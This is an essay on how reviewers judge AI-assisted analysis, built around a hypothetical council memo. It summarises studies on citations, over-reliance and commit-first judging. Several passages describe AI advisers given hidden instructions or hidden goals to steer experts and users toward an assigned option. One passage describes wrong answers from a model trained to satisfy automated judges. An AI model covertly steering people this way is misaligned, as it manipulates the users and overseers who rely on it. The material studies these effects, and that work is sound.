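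The extra material also made people less curious. When Theta was wrong, 65% of participants wanted to ask a follow-up question if it gave only its answer, compared with 26% if it also gave an explanation and sources. At the council, a memo with a page of reasons and a few links will probably also draw fewer questions than a bare recommendation, even if its figures are no better.

### When doctors can see the citations

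Experts might use citations better than members of the public answering trivia. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, asked practising US doctors to compare four AI systems' answers to medical questions in the doctors' own specialty. The systems were Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians that was also the source of the questions.

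A computer randomly assigned doctors, in a two-to-one ratio, to see answers either without or with their citations. In the main set of 620 questions, 100 doctors saw only the text and 49 also saw the citations. The doctors compared two answers at a time on five qualities, without being told which system wrote each one. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each system won minus the percentage it lost.

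| Quality | OpenEvidence: text only | OpenEvidence: with citations | Claude: text only | Claude: with citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +24.7 | +35.7 | −1.5 | −11.2 |
| Clinical usefulness | +29.6 | +46.2 | −13.7 | −23.8 |
| Source quality | +38.8 | +59.3 | −14.1 | −30.1 |
| Completeness | +30.9 | +51.6 | −3.8 | −15.6 |
| Ease of verification | +26.2 | +59.7 | −8.6 | −34.0 |

OpenEvidence led on every measure in both groups, and its lead was larger when doctors saw the citations. Ease of verification changed the most, which makes sense because doctors would use citations to verify an answer. The scores are relative and sum to zero across the four systems, so when one system gains, others have to lose. Claude's lower scores therefore don't mean that doctors disliked its citations.

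Feng and colleagues don't report a direct test of the difference between the groups. The margins of error overlap for accuracy and usefulness but not for source quality, completeness or ease of verification, so the changes in the last three are probably real.

The change in completeness ratings is odd, because a list of references doesn't make an answer cover more of the question. Doctors may have counted references as part of a complete answer, or thought better of the whole answer because it seemed well sourced. It's also odd that doctors who saw no citations still rated OpenEvidence's sources so highly. They may have relied on phrases in the text that named a guideline or a professional body, so a score for "source quality" may partly reflect how well sourced an answer sounds.

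These ratings can't show whether citations made doctors better judges, since the researchers had no independent record of which answers were accurate. Doctors took a median of 127 seconds per comparison to read two answers and give five ratings, which left little time to open a source. Kappa for ease of verification, calculated across both groups, was only 0.09, so doctors who saw the same pair of answers barely agreed about which was easier to verify.

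OpenEvidence had a large stake in the result, and it helped plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the doctors. None of the researchers worked for the company, and they fixed the statistical analysis in advance and carried it out without knowing which system was which. Still, the company emailed 12,000 doctors and only 149 completed the evaluation, about half of whom had OpenEvidence accounts. Citations could have helped those doctors recognise the company's answers, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge, so some of the larger lead might reflect loyalty or familiarity. Because recognition would be easier in the group that saw citations, it could distort the measured effect of citations as well as the ranking.

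### An agent that argues for one side

Many of the council's assumptions have no right answer, unlike Theta's questions. For example, reasonable people can disagree about whether to count pay or steady employment as the benefit of a training scheme. If a model argues well for one of them, a reviewer can't be wrong to accept it, but the model has still made the choice.

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested how often experts let this happen. The research comes from Anthropic, which makes the AI agent in the experiment and summarised the work in *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026). Fifty professional analysts experienced in estimating cause and effect used Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, to analyse data for an invented farming cooperative. The cooperative subsidised an advice service for farms, and its board had to decide whether to extend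 the service to everyone or end it.

The board's rule resembles the council's. The board wanted the service to raise productivity by about 3% to 4%, but hadn't defined productivity. The analysts had to make four choices to reach an estimate, and then recommend a policy. Turner (2026) reproduces the options in *AI advice and expert judgment*.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
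| What to measure | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences in level | Difference-in-differences, which compares changes over time |
| Which farms to cover | All members | Only farms that enrolled |
| How to weight farms | By how much they produce | Equally |
| What to recommend | End the service | Extend it |

According to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), each analytical choice could move the estimate by several percentage points. The threshold was 3% to 4%, so these choices were decisive assumptions.

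For each analyst and each decision, a random 50/50 draw determined which option the agent would favour. The analysts didn't know this. Hidden instructions told the agent to argue honestly for its assigned side, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly pointed the other way, as the German news site KIberblick reports in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

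The analysts chose the agent's side on 86% of the four analytical decisions. If the agent had no influence, the figure would be about 50%, because the coin flips were unrelated to what the analysts would have preferred. The researchers also express the effect as the difference between how often analysts chose an option when the agent favoured it and when the agent opposed it:

$$86\% - 14\% = 72 \text{ percentage points}$$

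Analysts who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed. About 60% switched when it disagreed, according to 新智元.

The direct effect on the final recommendation was weaker. When the agent favoured a policy, analysts were 17 points more likely to recommend it (p = 0.069). If the agent had no effect on the recommendation, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold. The agent's position also seemed to make analysts 23 points more likely to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate, but the evidence for this was weaker still (p = 0.110).

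The agent may still have influenced the policy recommendation, mainly by changing the estimate that the board's rule then turned into a recommendation. Using only the sides that coin flips had assigned on the analytical decisions, Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory, so it needs to be repeated with new analysts.

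Analysts may sometimes follow the agent to save time rather than because it persuaded them. The agent can immediately write the code for the method it prefers, and an analyst with an hour to work may accept that method if it is defensible. The experiment doesn't separate persuasion from saving time, but in both cases the agent's assigned preference determined the method.

### What the analysts reported afterwards

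Herdağdelen and colleagues found that the analysts could mostly recall what they had decided, and that over half felt the recommendation was more theirs than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any of their answers.

The 77% is not very surprising. There are only a few standard arguments for comparing changes over time, and an analyst who had never used the agent might give the same ones. A person asked why a method is suitable also has little reason to name whoever suggested it. But the combination matters for a later reviewer, because an analyst's report could contain a fluent and correct defence of a choice that a coin flip had settled, and nothing in the defence would reveal this.

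The researchers publicly registered their analysis plan, which limits the temptation to pick whichever analysis gives the best result. KIberblick points out that they registered it only after the first 17 participants had started. An effect of 72 points is too large to come from a convenient choice of analysis, so the late registration is a better reason for caution about smaller effects.

Another experiment suggests that a one-sided case can also lead people to worse choices. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes work by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, in which 233 people considered everyday problems such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling criticism at work. Each problem had four options, one of which the researchers had designed to be the best. Some AI advisers had a hidden goal of promoting a worse option, and they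 shifted people's preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points for financial decisions and 20 for emotional ones. For the financial decisions, 87% of people still called one kind of misleading adviser helpful, and 79% said the same of the other kind.

Those advisers had a dishonest aim, while Claude Code was arguing honestly for defensible options. But in both situations, people heard arguments for one side from a source they found useful. Users' satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that an adviser's assumptions suited them.

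### Did the agent reduce errors?

According to a Chinese press report, IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), 6% of the analyses by analysts who used Claude Code had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 55% of those by a small group who worked without AI. The median time was 65 minutes with Claude Code and 90 minutes without AI.

Only 11 people worked without the agent, so 55% means six of them, compared with three of the 50 who used it. A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the groups may not have been comparable. According to 新智元, the 11 had chosen to work without AI. Analysts who make that choice might be less used to current coding tools or have approached the task differently. The coin flips make the comparison between the agent's two sides fair, but not the comparison between using an agent and working without one.

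*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026) reports on 20 professionals who used the same AI agent on a data-science test from a company's hiring process. Those who delegated more of the work finished more of it but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, even though this meant finishing less. Delegation was not randomly assigned, so weaker participants may simply have delegated more.

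Both findings could be true. Everyone in the Anthropic experiment had passed a test on cause and effect, while the 20 professionals varied in their data-science expertise. People who know the field may catch an agent's mistakes or give it clearer instructions, while others may pass the mistakes on.

Expertise seems to protect reviewers less when an agent argues well for one of two reasonable options. According to IT之家, none of experience, education, self-rated skill or trust in AI reliably predicted who would resist the agent in the Anthropic experiment. With only 50 participants, nearly all of them skilled, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect. But a reviewer who looks for errors will find none here, because both options are correct. Turner notes that an analysis with sound code and calculations can still depend on choices its author barely considered.

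A low error rate is therefore an incomplete measure of quality. If the agent helps the council's analyst avoid mistakes in the earnings calculation but also persuades them to count only people who finish, the memo will contain fewer errors but may still reach the opposite recommendation. Similarly, if teams across many organisations use one model that tends to favour one option, their results will agree, and the agreement will look like independent confirmation.

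The researchers suggest that agents could present the strongest argument for each side, or ask for the user's view before giving their own. Asking first may not be enough, because many analysts abandoned a side they had already taken. But asking would at least create a record of the change, so a reviewer could ask what prompted it.

### The missing test of a neutral list

These studies used different people, tasks and measures, so comparing their percentages can't show whether context, sources or arguments have the largest effect. They do support a distinction between giving reviewers something independent to check an answer against and giving them an argument for it. Facts about the user are an independent check, and reviewers who had them agreed more and relied a little less on style. Sources can also be a check if someone reads them. Arguments for an answer made people more likely to accept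 it whether it was right or wrong, and when two assumptions were both reasonable, an argument for one usually determined which one the analyst adopted.

A neutral list of assumptions is partly a standard for judging the answer and partly an argument for it. Reviewers can compare the list with the real decision, as they can with the user's context. But the list comes from the answer, and reviewers may take it as evidence of careful work.

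None of the experiments shows which effect would be stronger. Malaviya and colleagues stated facts about the user, but not the assumptions that the answers had made about that user. Kim and colleagues attached supporting details and links. The OpenEvidence study varied whether doctors saw citations. Every analyst who used Claude Code had an agent that favoured one option, so that experiment has no group whose agent listed both options without favouring either.

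A neutral list of assumptions may help reviewers. People rejected Theta's wrong answers more often when the explanation contained a visible contradiction, and a visible false assumption gives reviewers a similar chance to catch an error. In Chu and colleagues' study, people were much better at leaving out disputed sentences when the software highlighted the evidence against those sentences. But extra material made Theta's users more confident and less likely to ask questions, even when the answer was wrong. Few of them opened the links, so reviewers might also skim a list of assumptions and judge the memo more favorably for having one.

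The council could test this on its own reviewers with several versions of each memo:

1. The memo with no assumptions stated, and some harmless background to keep the length similar.
2. The memo with a neutral list, including how the advice would change if each assumption were false.
3. The memo with the same list and an argument for the assumptions it uses.
4. The memo with the same list and the best argument for each alternative.

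Half of the memos should depend on an assumption that is false for the council, such as a repayment time that assumes nobody drops out when many people do. The other half should be sound. The council can run the comparison like a test with planted faults, but should also ask reviewers for a provisional view of the scheme before they read the advice.

The main result would be how often reviewers accept the sound memos and the faulty ones in each version. If the neutral list reduces acceptance of both by the same amount, it has only made reviewers more suspicious. If it mostly reduces acceptance of the faulty memos, it has helped reviewers distinguish the two. For assumptions with no right answer, the council could instead randomly vary which option the memo uses and measure how often reviewers choose the same one. A useful list would bring that rate closer to the rate at which they would have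 chosen that option without the memo.

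## Deciding what to do when the basis stays unclear

A reviewer can run every check on the council's memo and still not know where the 12% comes from. The council has to decide about the scheme anyway, so the reviewer's verdict needs to include what the official should do next.

### Five verdicts

| Verdict | Use it when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The decisive claims have support, and no remaining doubt could change the recommendation | An evaluation of everyone who started the course shows a 12% gain in each of three years |
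| Accept on a stated condition | One fact would settle the matter, and somebody can check it before the council spends the money | The evaluation covers only people who finished, and another office has the attendance records |
| Ask for more | A missing item could change the recommendation, and somebody probably has it | The memo mentions the training provider's evaluation but doesn't include it |
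| Redo the work independently | Nobody can follow how the answer was reached, but the data exist and somebody competent can analyse them | The 12% came from a lost spreadsheet, but the council holds the earnings records |
| Reject | Evidence contradicts a decisive claim, or the recommendation doesn't follow from the claims | The evaluation found a gain of 2% |

Auditors make a similar choice when they report on a company's accounts. IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026), a standard from Ireland's audit regulator, requires them to withhold a clean opinion if the evidence shows that the accounts are materially wrong, or if they can't get enough evidence to conclude otherwise. Under the New Zealand version, from XRB, the type of opinion also depends on how widely the problem affects the accounts. If the problem is confined, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which under the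 PCAOB's *AS 3105*, a US standard, means that the accounts are fair "except for" a named matter. This is close to accepting a memo on a condition. AUASB, the Australian standard-setter, requires sufficient evidence that the errors are both material and pervasive for an adverse opinion, the most severe kind, so an auditor who merely lacks evidence can't give one.

The council should keep the same distinction. If nobody can find a source for the 12%, the memo gives no good reason to extend the scheme or to end it. The council should choose a default for such cases, for example a short extension, before anyone reads the memo.

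Reviewers may also be reluctant to withhold a verdict once they have seen an answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered questions about small visual details in films and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI system nearly always got wrong. In the first experiment, people declined 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could consult it. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, and the rate fell from 35% without AI to 1% with it. When people had money at stake, it fell from 39% to 7%.

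Film trivia is very different from reviewing a memo, but these people could decline throughout, so adding "ask for more" to the council's form may not be enough. The form could also require reviewers to name the evidence for each decisive claim before they choose "accept".

### How much checking is worth paying for

Suppose the council will extend the scheme unless a check finds a problem. There is a 20% chance that the 12% leaves out people who quit the course. If it does, there is a 50% chance that counting them would change which decision is right. A check of the records has a 70% chance of finding the omission in time, and a wrong extension would waste $400,000.

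Among 100 such memos, 20 would contain the false assumption, and in 10 of those it would make the recommendation wrong. The check would catch seven, saving $2.8 million, or $28,000 per memo. The general rule is:

$$\text{most a check is worth} = a \times c \times d \times L$$

$$0.2 \times 0.5 \times 0.7 \times \$400{,}000 = \$28{,}000$$

Here $a$ is the chance that the assumption is false, $c$ the chance that the decision changes if it is false, $d$ the chance that the check finds the error, and $L$ the loss avoided. Tests with planted errors can be used to estimate $d$. If the reviewer would have noticed some of the errors without the check, only the additional errors it finds count.

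Cheap checks should usually come first. A phone call to the training provider is worth up to $8,000 even if it has only a 20% chance of exposing a problem that exists. If the call reveals no problem, the chance of a decision-changing error falls from 10% to about 8%. The most worth paying for the records check then falls to about $23,000, provided the two checks don't tend to miss the same errors.

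The rule leaves out several things that can change the answer:

- False alarms. If the check wrongly condemns a sound scheme 10% of the time, and losing a sound scheme costs $100,000, the expected cost is 0.9 × 0.1 × $100,000 = $9,000. The ceiling falls to $19,000.
- Delay. If each month of waiting costs $5,000 in lost benefits, a three-month study uses up $15,000 of what remains.
- Invented probabilities. Suppose the three chances could be anywhere from 10% to 30%, 25% to 75% and 50% to 90%. The original ceiling could then be anywhere from $5,000 to $81,000.

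That last range is wide, but it still supports a $2,000 check and rules out a $100,000 study. Before deciding on a $30,000 study, the reviewer should try to improve the guess that affects the result most.

The rule also assumes that the council would act on what it found. If it would extend the scheme whatever the records showed, the check is worth nothing. If it would end the scheme without the check, the check is valuable because it could keep a good scheme going, and the reviewer has to work out the loss from ending a good scheme instead.

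### What the memo has to show

A steady gain of 8% is enough to meet the council's three-year rule, so the reviewer only needs to establish whether the gain reaches 8% and lasts, not whether it reaches 12%.

A rough study can therefore be good enough. If an evaluation estimates a 12% gain with an error range of 9% to 15%, every value in that range is high enough, as long as the gain lasts. A range of 5% to 19% has the same midpoint but leaves the decision open.

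One inequality covers dropouts and fading gains as well. Let $f$ be the share of starters who finish, $g$ the first-year gain among finishers, and $r$ the share of the gain that survives from each year to the next. If people who leave early gain nothing, the scheme meets the council's rule when:

$$25{,}000 \times f \times g \times (1 + r + r^2) \geq 6{,}000$$

With $f = 1$ and $g = 0.12$, the scheme passes if $r$ is at least about 0.62, so a 12% gain can shrink by up to 38% a year. If only 80% of starters finish, $r$ must be at least about 0.82. If the evaluation follows everyone who started, its results already include the dropouts, so the reviewer should set $f$ to 1.

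The reviewer could write this verdict:

> The council should accept the recommendation only if, by 31 March, its analyst finds an evaluation showing that people who started the course, including those who left early, earned on average at least $6,000 more over three years than similar people who did not take it, even at the lower end of the margin of error. If the evaluation covers less than three years, the analyst should report the gain so far and how much the remaining years would have to add to reach $6,000. If the gain is clearly below $6,000, the council should reject the recommendation. If nobody finds an evaluation, the council should use its default and not count this memo for or against the scheme.

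A general warning such as "Treat the figures with caution" will probably do less than a verdict that names a task, a person and a date. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of studies on AI errors, found the weakest and most mixed evidence for general warnings. In one case, warning medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how they used its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked more promising, although few studies have tested them. The review also separates being sceptical of an answer, checking it and relying on it, because people can doubt an answer and use it anyway. Naming the task, person and date at least makes it obvious whether anyone did the check.

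### Whether asking for more helps

In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) tested how models choose between answering and seeking more information. They showed models 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the evidence in each of 50 synthetic patient cases, which made 200 situations. The models didn't know how much was hidden. They could give a diagnosis, ask for one more item or defer to a clinician. If a model asked, it chose a question from a list of the hidden items, received the answer from the patient's record, and then had to diagnose or defer.

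| Model | Decide | Ask | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.5% | 65.0% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 65.0% | 33.5% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 53.5% | 21.0% | 25.5% |

At least two models disagreed in 137 of the 200 situations. Some of this disagreement may come from their settings, since the researchers turned off GPT's reasoning but left the other models at their defaults. Even with all the evidence, Qwen asked for more in half of the cases, compared with 6% for Gemini and 2% for GPT. A model's request for more information is therefore weak evidence that anything useful is missing.

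For 105 of Qwen's requests, Yang and Wu also tried a random question from the same list. Qwen then gave a diagnosis 67.6% of the time after its own question and 57.1% after the random one, a borderline difference. It gave a correct diagnosis 43.8% of the time after its own question and 38.1% after the random one, a difference that could easily be chance. Of the diagnoses it gave, 64.8% were correct after its own question and 66.7% after the random one. The two questions were identical in 24 pairs. In the other 81, if deferring counts as better than a wrong diagnosis but worse than a correct one, Qwen's own question led to a better outcome 16 times, a worse one 16 times and an equal one 49 times.

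Targeted questions didn't clearly beat random ones, but this was a hard test for them. Every question on the list concerned evidence in that patient's own record, so even a random pick was probably relevant. Someone reviewing a memo has many more useless questions to avoid.

When Qwen could ask for information as well as diagnose or abstain, its correct diagnoses fell from 105 to 78, while its wrong ones fell only from 32 to 30. On complete records, wrong diagnoses fell from nine to two, but half of those cases ended with a request that nobody could fulfil. The cases don't specify when asking is the right choice, so the experiment can't show how often Qwen should have asked.

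Extra information seems to have made Qwen more likely to decide, but not more accurate, and a human reviewer could have the same problem. One precaution is to write down, before asking a question, which answers would change the verdict. The answer to "Does the 12% include people who left early?" could change it, but the answer to "Why does the course raise pay?" could not, because the council's rule counts the gain regardless of its cause.

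### Recording a view before reading the answer

If reviewers record a view before reading the memo, the council can see what the memo changed. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses people's own predictions in this way, as part of a benchmark for how well they combine their judgement with a model's advice. It is less certain whether recording a view improves the final judgement.

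In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had 150 people judge invented defendants from witness statements, with advice from a fictitious AI system. In the last of three cases, the advice contradicted the statements. Among people who judged before seeing the advice, 66% got the case right, compared with 37% of those who judged afterwards. The first group could then revise their answers after seeing the wrong advice, and only 43% of their revised answers were right. In the other group, 34% were right after responding to the same advice, and this nine-point difference could be chance. A second experiment with 260 people and nine cases also found that first judgements were better when people made them before seeing the advice, but it found no clear gain once they had seen it.

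Few people adopted the wrong advice outright. In the first experiment, people rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low, and the counts imply that 32 of the 74 who had judged first ended on "medium". Many of them had apparently compromised between the answer the evidence supported and the wrong advice.

When the advice is good, seeing it before forming a view may even help. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 doctors to see an AI's diagnosis before or after forming their own. Doctors scored 85% when they saw the AI's diagnosis first and 82% when they formed their own first, not a significant difference. They scored 75% before seeing any AI advice, and the AI alone scored 87%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group did 8.9 points better. Because the AI was accurate, doctors could score well by following it,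 whether or not they had judged its advice well, so the council shouldn't expect the same result from a memo with an unsupported figure.

Other studies also report mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that, in one-off decisions, making people commit to a judgement first reduces over-reliance more dependably than explanations do. It also reports that three interventions meant to force more careful thought failed in a study of psychiatric risk assessments. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), the benefit of deciding first seemed to disappear when the AI argued directly against the person's choice. The analysts who switched sides after Claude Code disagreed with them fit that pattern. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found, in a study of pathologists, that time pressure can make things worse.

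Recording a view still takes little enough effort to be worth doing, but the reviewer should also write down the reasons for it and what evidence would justify changing it. They should read the sources before the memo. In *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 people judged products from customer reviews and AI summaries, and the summaries had more influence on people who read them first.

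A reviewer who wants a model's independent opinion shouldn't show it the recorded view. Everett and colleagues instructed their AI to analyse the case independently first. Even so, when it had seen a doctor's three initial diagnoses, its own list included all three in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when it hadn't seen any.

Automated judges can benefit much more from committing to an answer first. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found that a judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers to school maths problems when it worked through the problem with the answer in view, and 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer first.

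This works only if the judge can do the task. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, let a search program generate code and keep whatever an automated judge scored highly. On one task, the number of faulty programs with high scores was 90 out of 96 in one run and 93 in another, and committing first cut it to zero. On another task, committing first raised the number from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75, because the judge's own solution was wrong. The larger of two judges solved the first task in only one of three attempts, while the smaller solved it every time. The same caution applies to the verdict "redo the work independently". Before paying for an analyst or a model to redo the earnings calculation, the council should test them on a similar one with a known answer.

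### Combining reviewers who disagree

Suppose one reviewer thinks the scheme raises pay by 16%, while another suspects that most of the rise would have happened anyway and puts the gain at 4%. Their average is 10%, which passes the 8% test, but neither reviewer believes it. Averaging also hides the best reason to investigate, which is that the scheme has a 50% chance of failing if each reviewer is equally likely to be right. A check with a 70% chance of revealing such a failure is then worth up to 0.5 × 0.7 × $400,000 = $140,000, five times the earlier ceiling.

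The council can keep the disagreement visible by having each reviewer write a verdict, the assumption it depends on and the evidence that would change it, before seeing anyone else's. Somebody then lists where the reviewers agree and differ, much as Everett and colleagues' AI did for the doctors. What happens next depends on the kind of disagreement:

- If reviewers disagree about a fact, such as whether the evaluation includes dropouts, somebody checks it.
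- If they read the memo differently, the official asks for clarification or gets a recommendation for each reading.
- If they want different things from the scheme, such as higher pay or steadier work, the council decides.

The verdict should record any remaining disagreement: "Two reviewers accept the memo. The third would reject it unless the comparison group also applied for the course." A majority shouldn't overrule an objection that names an assumption and explains how the recommendation fails without it. But a general feeling that the memo is weak shouldn't block it, because one cautious reviewer could then stop every memo. Agudo and colleagues suggest letting an outside auditor or a committee make the final decision when a person and an AI disagree, and the council could do the same when two people disagree.

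An AI can also serve as one of the reviewers. In fact-checking experiments, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that combining human and AI ratings based on confidence was more accurate than using either alone. Human raters over-relied on the AI's help when it showed them its verdict and confidence, but not when it showed them search results and passages. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) found that second opinions from other people reduced over-reliance when users chose to ask for them, but only if those opinions agreed with the AI fairly often.

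Agreement between reviewers is reassuring only if they would make different mistakes. Zhou took wrong answers from a model trained to satisfy an automated judge and showed them to three judges from different model families. All three accepted 55% of them, so the council shouldn't treat three such judges as three independent reviewers.
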